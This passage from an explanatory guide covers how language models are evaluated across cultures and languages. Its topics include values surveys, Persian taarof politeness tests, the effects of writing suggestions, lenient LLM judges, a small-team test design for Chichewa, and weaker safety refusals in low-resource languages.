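| Gemma 3 | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Some of the distance in the first column is unavoidable, because one set of answers can't be close to both Jordan and the United States. The models' positions on the map are better evidence of a shared leaning, because the models came from three companies yet clustered together towards the self-expression end. The tuned instruction brought GPT-OSS 120B 4.29 units closer to Jordan but only 0.14 closer to the United States, presumably because the model had started much nearer to the United States.

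Naming the country cut the average distance by 29% to 56%. A model may still understate how much countries differ. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers with survey data on six cultural dimensions and found that the models' answers for every country clustered near the middle of nearly all six.

Asking a model about its values may also be a poor way to predict what it will do. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that direct questions can trigger a model's safety training. A model's answer about abortion, for example, may reflect what developers taught it to say about controversial subjects rather than the assumptions it would bring to a story about a pregnant teenager.

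### When the layout of a question changes the answer

A more basic objection is that models may have no stable values to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. They reversed the order of the options, so that 1 meant "not at all important" instead of "very important", or asked the models to answer with an option's wording instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning. Yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the layout of a questionnaire could matter more than the difference between two nations.

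They found the same instability when models made decisions. In an imaginary hiring task, models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating changed its preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but barely affected its preference about hierarchy.

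In their most striking example, Khan and colleagues revisited a study that had made GPT-4o choose between saving people in different countries. That study concluded that GPT-4o valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when Khan and colleagues offered it four options, none of them neutral, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added that as a fifth option.

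Researchers tried to make models answer like the people of a particular country. Even when software tuned the instructions, the models' answers differed from people's answers, on average, 1.94 times as much as different countries' answers differed from each other. Asking Brazilians would be a better way to guess what Indonesians think than asking a model to play an Indonesian. Part of the gap may be a statistical effect, because each country's figure averages many people's answers, and averages vary less than single answers.

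This seems to contradict the table above, where naming a country helped every model. One likely reason is that the map reduces ten answers to two numbers, so an error in one answer can cancel an error in another. Eren and colleagues also varied only the description of the imaginary respondent and kept the options in the same order. The map is therefore reasonable evidence of a model's default leaning, found in models from several companies, but weak evidence that a model can answer as people from a given country would.

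Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers who run such tests decide in advance which comparisons to report, so that nobody can pick the layout with the most dramatic result. A team testing its own service should also shuffle the options and include a neutral one.

### What people know and do

Questions about everyday knowledge are easier to grade, because most of them have a right answer. They need local authors, since questions translated from English are mostly about life in English-speaking countries. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote *Global PIQA* (2025) by hand. It tests practical common sense in 141 language varieties. One part has separate questions for each language, and more than half of these mention local foods, customs or traditions. The questions in the other part are less tied to particular cultures and are the same in all 131 varieties it covers, so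 researchers can compare languages directly.

Leading models have high average scores on the test. LLM Stats' *Global PIQA*, an online ranking of 11 models, puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro first with 93.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus third with 89.8%. But a model that scored 93.8% in 99 languages and 55% in the hundredth would still average 93.4%. The test's paper reports gaps in accuracy of up to 68% between languages on the shared questions, so a team should look up the score for the language it plans to serve.

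IndQA goes deeper into one country. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes how 261 Indian experts, including a Tamil poet, a chess grandmaster and a scholar of Odishan temples, wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. One of the 12 is Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. The questions call for explanations, so the experts also wrote criteria for grading each answer and gave each criterion a number of points. Another model checks which criteria an answer meets:

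score = points for criteria met ÷ total points available

Suppose an answer about a wedding custom can earn 5 points for naming the right community, 3 for explaining the custom's origin and 2 for noting that it is dying out. An answer that does only the first two scores 80%.

For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed. This left room to measure progress but made the test unusually hard, so a low score doesn't mean that a model knows little about India. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage against competitors' models, which weren't used to filter the questions. Because each language has different questions, a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. The test is most useful for comparing successive versions of one model, and OpenAI reports that its models have improved significantly but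 still have substantial room to do better.

### How people speak politely

Manners are harder to test, because they depend on who is speaking to whom. *Taarof* is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean what they literally say. When a taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", he expects her to insist on paying. A model that answers for her with "That's very kind, thank you!" is polite by American standards, but it accepts a free ride that the driver didn't mean to give.

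Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, built a test of 450 short role plays from academic descriptions of taarof. In 70% of them, taarof is expected. For example, an employee whose boss offers to pour him a coffee should decline at first. In the other 30%, taarof would be a mistake. If an employee brings in a special tea from her own culture, the chief executive should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful.

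The researchers had five models reply to each scene, and recruited 33 people to reply to 30 of the scenes. They then used GPT-4 to judge whether each model's reply matched the expected behaviour. Its judgement matched a human's in 94% of the 50 cases they checked.

| Who replied | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
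| Heritage speakers, who have family ties to the language | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models handled taarof about as well as foreigners did. An ordinary politeness check would have missed the problem. A program that detects polite language rated 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 as polite, but only 41.7% of the model's replies were right in scenes that called for taarof.

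Much of the failure came from using English. When the researchers translated the scenes into Persian, GPT-4o improved by 33 points and DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. These models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English answers reflected. The human groups had only 11 people each, and all five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The pattern is still a good reason for a team to test its service in the language its users will type.

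Many chatbots need to interpret refusals. An Iranian user who turns down an offer of help may be doing so out of politeness and waiting for a second offer, so a service can reasonably repeat it once. It shouldn't do the same when it asks to share her medical records or tries to sell her something, because ignoring a genuine "no" in those cases does much more harm than taking a polite refusal literally.

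### How writing suggestions change what people write

A model that writes in the style of another culture can also change how its users write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned people to write alone or with suggestions from GPT-4o. Whenever people in the second group paused, they saw up to ten suggested words in grey, as in many email programs, and could press a key to accept them.

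GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Its first celebrity suggestion never matched the person an Indian participant ended up writing about. Even so, Indians accepted more of the suggestions than Americans did (25% versus 19%), and suggested text made up more of their essays (53% versus 42%).

To compare styles, the researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.

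That could mean both groups had moved towards a neutral style. So the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and did the reverse. Suggestions brought Indians closer to Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans closer to Indians' natural style by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the first is nearly twice the second.

They also trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written an essay. Its accuracy was 90.6% on essays written alone and 83.5% on those written with suggestions. For emails about leave, suggestions reduced its accuracy from 82.9% to 60.0%, barely better than the 55% it would get by always guessing "Indian". Such emails mention few dishes or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they mentioned. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, since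 suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts for Indians and Americans.

The essays give a sense of what was lost. One person who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps, but wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". An essay written without suggestions described a Malabar-style biryani with nutmeg in the recipe and lemon pickle on the side, while one written with them described a biryani with "rich flavors and spices". The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it was.

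The evidence that people changed their actual preferences is weak. No Indian who wrote alone chose sushi as a favourite food, while three of the 36 who wrote with suggestions did. Indian public figures appeared in 54% of the celebrity essays written alone and 44% of those written with suggestions. With so few people, chance could explain both differences.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. Indians used more of the suggested text, which may partly explain why their writing changed more. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier use is itself a cultural difference and would occur in real life too, which is fair if the aim is to predict the effects of such tools. The statistical tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

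The paper's claim that Americans gained more efficiency also needs qualifying. Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, and the difference was not significant. Indians gained less only when the gain was measured per accepted suggestion, possibly because they had to edit the suggestions more often.

### Stereotyped portrayal

A model can misrepresent a culture by writing bland text that leaves it out or by relying on stereotypes. The taarof study found an example of stereotyping using 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the user was a man or a woman. GPT-4o behaved correctly towards women in 43.6% of cases and towards men in 30.9%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap.

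The models' explanations were worse than their scores suggested. In one scene, a woman offers a co-worker some of her lunch. GPT-4o correctly declined, but explained that sharing food wasn't appropriate in Iran "especially given our genders". In another, it refused to let a woman pay for dinner, saying that men customarily pay. Taarof calls for a polite refusal in both scenes, whoever makes the offer. A grader who checked only whether the model had declined would have passed both replies, although both misrepresent Iranian manners.

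Gohari Sadr and colleagues leave open whether the models distort Iranian expectations or reflect real differences, since some research suggests that Iranians use more taarof with women. But non-Iranian participants also explained their answers with ideas such as "men should carry the heavier loads", so the models may reflect an outsider's view.

Pictures can misrepresent a place in similar ways. Qadri and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that image generators failed to produce cultural objects and repeated clichés when depicting non-Western cultures. A designer can look for both kinds of error by changing one detail of a request at a time, such as the country or the person's sex, and asking people from the place to review the results. For text, the reviewers should read the explanations as well as the answers.

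### What designers can do

The easiest remedy is to name the user's country or culture in the instructions. This works well for facts such as public holidays and school terms. It is less reliable for opinions, as the 180-question experiment showed, and for manners. Removing the words "in Iran" from the taarof scenes hardly changed the larger models' results, while switching to Persian improved them a great deal. Naming a country may also lead to stereotyping, since GPT-4o's explanations for its wrong answers cited Iranian custom.

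Post-training on local examples had a larger effect on manners. In the taarof study, the smallest version of Llama 3 initially gave correct responses in 37.2% of the scenes that called for taarof. Adding 12 sample exchanges to its instructions raised this to 57.6%. Training the model on good replies raised it to 59.0%, so a team that can't train a model would have lost little by using the samples instead. The best method was *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model a better and a worse reply to the same message and adjusts it to favour the better one. It raised accuracy to 79.5%, close to the level of native speakers.

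The model also improved on scenes where taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. The training set had only 532 examples, few enough for a small team to write and check. But the test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes and contained only one exchange each, so the model might do less well in a long conversation.

Training on more text in the language does not replace such examples. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 that an Iranian company trained further on Persian, scored slightly lower than Llama 3 itself in situations that called for taarof.

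A service can also ask users about their culture instead of guessing it from their name or location. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that writing tools invite users to upload samples of their own writing or fill in a short profile. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also want users to control how a service adapts to them. But a long form will drive people away, and a Malawian farmer who speaks to Ulangizi through an agent has no writing samples to upload. A short question at the right moment, such as "Will this be a religious ceremony?", is often enough. A service that doesn't need the answer again shouldn't store it, because religion and ethnicity are sensitive.

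When a question has several good answers, the service can offer more than one. Someone writing a letter of condolence, for example, could choose between a formal version and a more intimate one. Multiple answers take longer to read, are awkward over the phone and use more tokens, which costs most in languages such as Odia. They also help only if they differ in a relevant way. For an Indian user, a list of pizza, sushi and hamburgers represents Indian food no better than pizza alone.

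### Countries are poor stand-ins for cultures

Nearly all of this research treats each country as a single culture. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that "India" and "the US" each contain many cultures, and that grouping them together may itself help erase the smaller ones. A country's average can also fail to represent anyone in it. If half the country answers 1 on a four-point question and the other half answers 4, a model that perfectly matches the average of 2.5 will match nobody's answer.

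The usual defence of using country averages is that countries have large, regular surveys and most smaller groups do not. Country averages have also shown that models from different companies lean the same way. This justifies using them to check a model's defaults, but not to decide how to treat a person. Heritage speakers got taarof, the Persian custom of elaborate courtesy, right 60% of the time and native speakers 82%, so a service that switched to it based on an Iranian surname would misjudge many people.

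Surveys also allow finer comparisons than most researchers make. The World Values Survey records details such as respondents' age, sex and education, so a team could compare a model's answers with those of young women in a country instead of with everyone's. Comparisons with smaller groups are less certain, though, because they rely on fewer respondents.

### Where individual rights set a limit

A model that matches a country's values more closely may serve some of its people worse. Two of the ten questions behind the values map ask whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified. In a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a model can therefore improve its cultural alignment by giving answers that condemn it, and those answers will harm a gay teenager who asks for advice.

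*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) looks for this conflict in five models. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The models answered questions from the World Values Survey, and three of them (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then judged by majority vote whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers conclude that models less aligned with Western values gave more answers that violated rights. Some models agreed, for example, that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

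The figures support that conclusion only weakly. BLOOM, the least Western model, had the highest rate of violations at 15.6%, and GPT-4 had the lowest at 11.9%. But Qwen, also less Western, had almost the same rate (14.0%) as GPT-3.5 (13.9%), the most Western of the five. Llama 3 was more Western than Qwen but had a higher rate, 14.7%. Under the Arab and Southeast Asian human rights charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. With only five models, differences in how well developers trained them could easily explain the results. All five are also now old.

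In a survey, 91% of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, but only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan did. A model that matched the majority view in Tajikistan would tell a woman beaten by her husband that he might have been justified. It would also misrepresent the nearly one in four people there who reject such violence entirely.

One reply is that a model can describe a norm without endorsing it. A researcher who asks what most people in Tajikistan think should get an accurate answer, and a woman who asks whether her husband may hit her should hear that he may not and learn where to get help. This distinction resolves many cases, but a service that gives advice has to recommend something, and the recommendation will rest on somebody's values.

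Human rights are the most widely accepted limit. Critics call them Western too, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948. African, Arab and Southeast Asian states have since written their own charters. These differ in emphasis, and the African one gives more weight to the rights of groups, but Zhou and colleagues note that all share a commitment to dignity and equality.

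An instruction to "respect human rights" is too vague to guide a model. When two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, they disagreed on 12% of them, mostly over gender equality and discrimination. For example, they couldn't agree on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. A designer should therefore define the limit in writing with worked examples, and have local people, including women and members of minorities, review those examples.

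Most cultural differences are well within any such limit. A health service can adapt its greetings, its examples and how directly it raises a painful subject. It can tell a woman that many families in her area expect a wife to consult her husband before she visits a clinic. It shouldn't tell her that she must consult him, or withhold the clinic's address until she does. If she wants to follow the custom, the service can help her plan what to tell him.

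## Measuring whether a service works equally well

Advice in Yoruba can be courteous and suit life in Nigeria, yet still be wrong more often than advice in English. To find out whether it is, a team has to compare the quality of advice in the two languages. Model makers publish some figures on quality by language, but these cover few languages and mostly come from exam questions.

### The gap on current models

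The best models answer multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects nearly as well in other languages as in English, at least in the languages their makers report. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives scores on Global-MMLU, which extends MMLU, an English test made up of such questions, to 42 languages. The table shows the scores of four Anthropic models in five of those languages, as percentages of each model's English score.

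| Model | French | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Choosing Haiku, the smallest of the four models, over Fable widens the gap by 1.9 points in French and 11.5 in Yoruba. A team that switches to a smaller model to save money should therefore check its low-resource languages first.

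Reporting a score as a percentage of the English score can also make a gap look small. If a model answered 90% of questions correctly in English, a Yoruba score 87% as high would be 78.3%. The model would then give wrong answers to 21.7% of questions in Yoruba, more than twice the 10% in English.

Anthropic ran the models at their highest effort setting, which many services would find too slow or expensive. It lists only English and 14 other languages, leaving out 27 of the test's 42. Chichewa, Hausa, Amharic and Odia do not appear. The company advises developers to test the languages they need.

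Other published results rely on similar exams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but the only tests in its multilingual section are Global-MMLU and MILU, an exam in Indian languages. According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, OpenAI also used MMLU to assess GPT-5's languages in 2025, and the model did only slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessors.

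Some tests cover far more languages but measure knowledge about a language rather than the ability to use it. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the grammar of 2,660 languages, with questions such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The best model, GPT-4o, got 36.7% right, and always choosing the most common answer would have done better. Even a model that answers such questions correctly may still be unable to explain a prescription in that language.

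### What translated exams measure

MMLU's subjects include United States history, and its law questions are based on American law. Translated into Yoruba, these law questions test whether a model can discuss American law in that language, but not whether it knows anything about Nigerian law.

Translation can also make a question harder or easier. It can complicate the sentences or make the right answer share more words with the question, as da Silva and Eicher point out in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026). Outright mistakes lower the highest possible score. Suppose that translators garble 5% of four-option questions so badly that nobody can answer them. A model that knows everything would get the other 95% right and guess a quarter of the garbled ones:

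0.95 + (0.05 × 0.25) = 96%

The translation alone would make it seem to have a gap of nearly 4 points, which is larger than Fable 5.2's reported shortfall in Yoruba.

Locally written questions avoid these problems, but they usually differ from one language to the next, as in IndQA, so their scores can't be compared across languages. A team therefore needs parallel questions to measure the gap between languages, and local questions to learn whether the service suits its users.

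Multiple-choice exams are also limited because the model never has to write anything. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) compared exam results for six versions of three open models with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The correlation with people's ratings was −0.09 for a translated mathematics test and −0.26 for INCLUDE, an exam of locally sourced questions. But the translated mathematics scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on an English mathematics test, and the INCLUDE scores had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on an English knowledge test. These correlations are rough because they come from only six versions, but they suggest that such exams mostly rank models by their reasoning and knowledge.

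### Translating there and back

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a test that requires models to write in several languages. The model being tested translates an English passage through four other languages in turn, then back into English. A second model compares the result with the original, so it only needs to read English. The score starts at 100, and the second model deducts 1 point for a slight awkwardness, 5 for an error that changes the meaning, and 25 for a critical error, such as invented content. A passage passes if it scores at least 80.

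The researchers sent 200 passages through each of eight language chains. The African chain was Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the South American one was Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. The table gives the percentage of passages that passed.

| Model | Three high-resource chains | African chain | South American chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 78.5% | 40.0% |
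| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 89.5% | 41.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5 | 89.8% | 30.5% | 7.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash averaged 59.2% on the two low-resource chains, and the next best model, Gemma 4, averaged 32.0%. Newer models may do better, but the drop is far larger than you would expect from the exam scores.

Part of the drop comes from chaining five translations together. If every translation were equally likely to spoil a passage, a pass rate of 40% would mean that about 83% of passages survived each step. A chain also doesn't show which language caused the failure. A team would learn more from translating its own passages into one language and back. Those passages should include everyday messages, because slang and informal writing were the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 30.8% across all the models.

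The test can also miss bad writing. A model might produce stilted Hausa and still translate it back into good English. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They found that models ranked similarly on passages chosen to be difficult, such as idioms, but those comparisons were also in English. Their strongest evidence, a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings on LMArena, comes from seven widely used languages, including French and Chinese. A failed round trip is a good reason to delay a launch, but a successful one doesn't show that Hausa speakers would find the writing natural.

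### When only the source text changes language

Many services look up an answer in a document, so they also have to understand what the document says. Da Silva and Eicher isolated this skill by giving five models each article in different languages, using professional human translations. The question, the reference answer and the model's reply were always in English. They used 150 articles and 16 languages, plus Portuguese for comparison.

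Each reply received a score from 0 to 1 based on how many words it shared with the reference answer. On the harder questions, the average was 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 lower with articles in the 16 languages, a drop of about 17%. Memorisation of the articles probably doesn't explain this gap, because it was slightly larger for articles published after the models' training data ended. For questions written by people rather than generated for the study, the gap was 0.152, nearly twice as large.

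These figures are weaker evidence about low-resource languages than they first appear. Portuguese has plenty of text, yet its score was 0.061 below English, over three-quarters of the total gap. The scoring method may explain some of this. A model that reads an English article can reuse its wording, which is likely to match the English reference answer, while a model that reads Portuguese has to choose its own English words and may lose points for a correct paraphrase.

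People's judgements suggest that part of the gap is real. When they compared two replies without knowing which article each was based on, they preferred the one from the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time when they had a preference. But they agreed poorly when they rated replies one at a time. Languages with more data generally had smaller gaps, though Swahili's gap was smaller than Portuguese's.

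A clinic with the same leaflet in English and Fon, a language of Benin, could test whether its service answers questions better when given the English version. The clinic would have to check answers written in Fon separately, since the models in this study never wrote in Fon.

### Lenient judges

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many teams use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other models' answers. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges apply the same standard in every language. They gave eight models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations that people had checked. Four were general-purpose judges that scored answers from 1 to 5. The other four were reward models, which developers use to score answers during post-training.

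The answers had identical content and should have scored the same, but the general-purpose judges gave those in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew 0.4 to 0.5 points more than those in Italian, French and Spanish. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. With the same pass mark for every language, the reward models' acceptance rates differed by up to about 43 percentage points between languages. On safety questions, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Two newer judges had smaller gaps, between 14 and 33 points.

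Developers usually test a judge by checking whether it can pick the better of two answers in the same language. Most of these judges could do this over 90% of the time, so the usual test would have missed that they scored some languages more leniently than others. They tended to give higher scores in languages where they were less certain, but uncertainty explained only part of the leniency.

Suppose a team accepts any answer that scores at least 4, and its judge scores French answers accurately but adds 0.5 to every Hindi answer's score. Out of 100 answers in each language, 70 French answers and 55 Hindi ones deserve at least 4, and another 20 Hindi answers deserve between 3.5 and 4. The judge passes 70 French answers and 75 Hindi ones. Hindi therefore appears to be 5 percentage points ahead when it is 15 points behind, and 20 substandard Hindi answers reach users.

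The team can subtract the extra 0.5 from the Hindi scores. Zhou and colleagues found that a correction of this kind reduced the gap in acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. The team has to calculate the correction from identical answers in both languages, or from native speakers' grades. If it instead adjusted the pass mark until the same share of its own answers passed in each language, it would hide the real gap in quality.

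Far more text is available in Hindi and Hebrew than in Chichewa, so the same correction may not work for Chichewa. A judge model that handles Chichewa poorly might grade more leniently, or its scores might mean very little. Published comparisons can have the same problem. A language model did most of the grading in Beibitkhan's test of Kazakh and Mongolian, so the true gap with English may be wider than the measured one.

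### Local tests and different rankings

A model that leads on English tests may not lead on a test made for local users. Researchers at Stanford University built HELM Arabic with Arabic.ai, a company that makes Arabic models. The benchmark combines seven tests of academic subjects, grammar and regional safety issues. According to Stanford HAI, Arabic.ai's LLM-X came first with 0.86 out of 1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.82) and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (0.81). The result suggests that a regional company can compete with much larger ones. But Arabic.ai helped develop the benchmark, so a buyer should look for confirmation from an independent test.

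The Indic LLM Arena, run by the research group AI4Bharat at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lets people compare models' answers in more than 20 Indian languages. Stanford HAI presents the arena's results as a similar pattern, but global models led. GPT-5.2 was rated 1,314, GPT-5.1 1,298 and Gemini 3 Flash 1,288. None of the 27 models in Stanford HAI's chart came from an Indian company, so the ranking can't show whether an Indian company's model would have won.

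Some cheaper models did beat more expensive ones. Gemini 3 Flash finished ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (1,256), and GPT-5 nano (1,167) finished ahead of GPT-5 Pro (1,142). These leads are small. On the usual scale for such ratings, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

Gemini 3 Flash's 32-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro means it would get about 55% of votes when users choose between the two. That is too small a lead to show that users will notice a difference, but it is enough to justify trying Flash, the cheaper model, first.

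### Four ways to sum up the scores

A team comparing models across several languages will want to summarize each model's scores in a single number, and how it does so can determine which model ranks first. In this invented example, each score is the percentage of answers that users could safely act on, and the team considers a score of 70% usable.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
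| Language 1 (60 million speakers) | 96 | 88 | 66 | 74 |
| Language 2 (25 million) | 74 | 69 | 66 | 72 |
| Language 3 (10 million) | 50 | 68 | 66 | 71 |
| Language 4 (5 million) | 32 | 59 | 66 | 43 |
| Average over speakers | 83 | 80 | 66 | 72 |
| Average over languages | 63 | 71 | 66 | 65 |
| Worst language | 32 | 59 | 66 | 43 |
| Share of languages at 70 or above | 50% | 25% | 0% | 75% |

A different model comes first on each measure. Model A has the best average over speakers because it does very well in the largest language. Model B has the best average over languages. Model C's lowest score is higher than any other model's, although the model isn't good enough in any language. Model D is usable in the most languages, but it fails more than half the time in the fourth language.

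The share above a threshold is the measure closest to the team's actual decision about whether to offer the service in a given language. But it depends heavily on where the team sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 65 would move Model C from last place to first, with every language counted as usable. The team should therefore choose the threshold before it sees the scores, based on the harm a wrong answer could do. A tool that suggests recipes can have a lower threshold than one that answers medical questions.

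Averages are useful for tracking progress, but they can hide a failure. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 86.7% across all eight round-trip chains but only 40.0% on the South American one.

The team can often use different models for different languages. Here, it could use Model A for the first two languages and Model D for the third, which would make the service usable in all three. The team couldn't have seen this option from a single score for each model. No model is good enough in the fourth language, so the team should hold back the service there or have people answer instead.

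### A test that a small team can run

Suppose a team runs a farm advice service in English and Chichewa. The team can begin by collecting 100 questions, half from English speakers and half from Chichewa speakers, and having a professional translate each half into the other language. If all the questions were first written in English, only the Chichewa versions would contain translation errors and foreign subject matter. The questions should cover the topics users ask about and match the way they write, including spelling mistakes and mixed languages. If the service accepts voice, speakers of each language should record the questions.

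The team then runs every question through the whole service, using the same settings its users will have. Testing the language model alone would miss errors in speech recognition or document search.

Two bilingual speakers independently grade all 200 answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. The same people grade both languages because separate graders might be stricter in one than the other. For each answer, they decide whether a farmer could safely act on it. This yes-or-no judgment is easier to apply consistently than a score out of 5. An agronomist checks the facts, and a third speaker settles disagreements. At three minutes an answer, each of the two graders needs ten hours, and the team should pay for that time.

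Bilingual graders may understand awkward Chichewa because they recognise the English behind it. So the team should also read some of the answers to about ten people who speak only Chichewa, and ask them what they would do next. An answer has failed if several of them would spray the wrong crop, even if the graders rated it highly.

Suppose that 88 English answers and 76 Chichewa answers are usable. Looking at each pair, the team finds 15 questions that worked only in English and 3 that worked only in Chichewa. The gap is

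(15 − 3) ÷ 100 = 12 percentage points

With so few questions, chance could have made the gap look larger or smaller. The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(15 + 3 − (15 − 3)² ÷ 100) ÷ 100 = 8 percentage points

The true gap is therefore probably between 4 and 20 points. This shows that Chichewa is behind, but not whether the problem is minor or serious. Doubling the number of questions would reduce the margin to just under 6 points. The 15 questions that failed only in Chichewa are as useful as the score, because the team can trace each one through the service and find the step that went wrong.

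After that, an LLM judge can reduce the amount of grading speakers have to do. The team can have it score the same answers and compare its scores with the speakers' grades in each language. If the scores and grades agree well in Chichewa, the team can use the judge to compare new versions of the service within that language. Speakers should still grade a fresh sample before each major release and whenever the supplier changes the model. The team should keep the questions private, since a model trained on them could score well without having improved.

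## Running the service: safety, errors and human help

The people who write a team's test questions want the service to work, but after launch some users will ask for help committing a crime. Others will ask about an overdose or a violent husband. The service has to refuse the first group and help the second in every language it accepts.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and many developers also add a separate program, called a filter, that checks messages and replies for harmful content. Both learn mostly from dominant languages, and safety tests also favor those languages. Most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on testing whether models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems.

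### How much protection other languages lose

Models that anyone can download sometimes fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studies these failures but reports only overall results, because working examples could help people misuse the models.

*AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' responses to requests in ten African languages and to English translations of the same requests. Models refused fewer harmful requests in most of the African languages than in English, though Amharic and Swahili were partial exceptions. The size of the gap depended on which of two programs counted the refusals. The program that could process longer texts counted more refusals in the African languages, possibly because the other had cut some texts short.

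Newer models have closed most of the safety gap in some languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Korea AI Safety Institute and the data company Scale AI, tested 13 models on an established set of harmful requests in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese.

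Models differed widely around that average. The gap was close to zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (both since superseded), 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points for a small Llama model. The paper says every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8 points. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese each have tens of millions of speakers, so the result is weak evidence about less widely spoken languages such as Kanuri or Dagbani.

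### What governments found when they tested together

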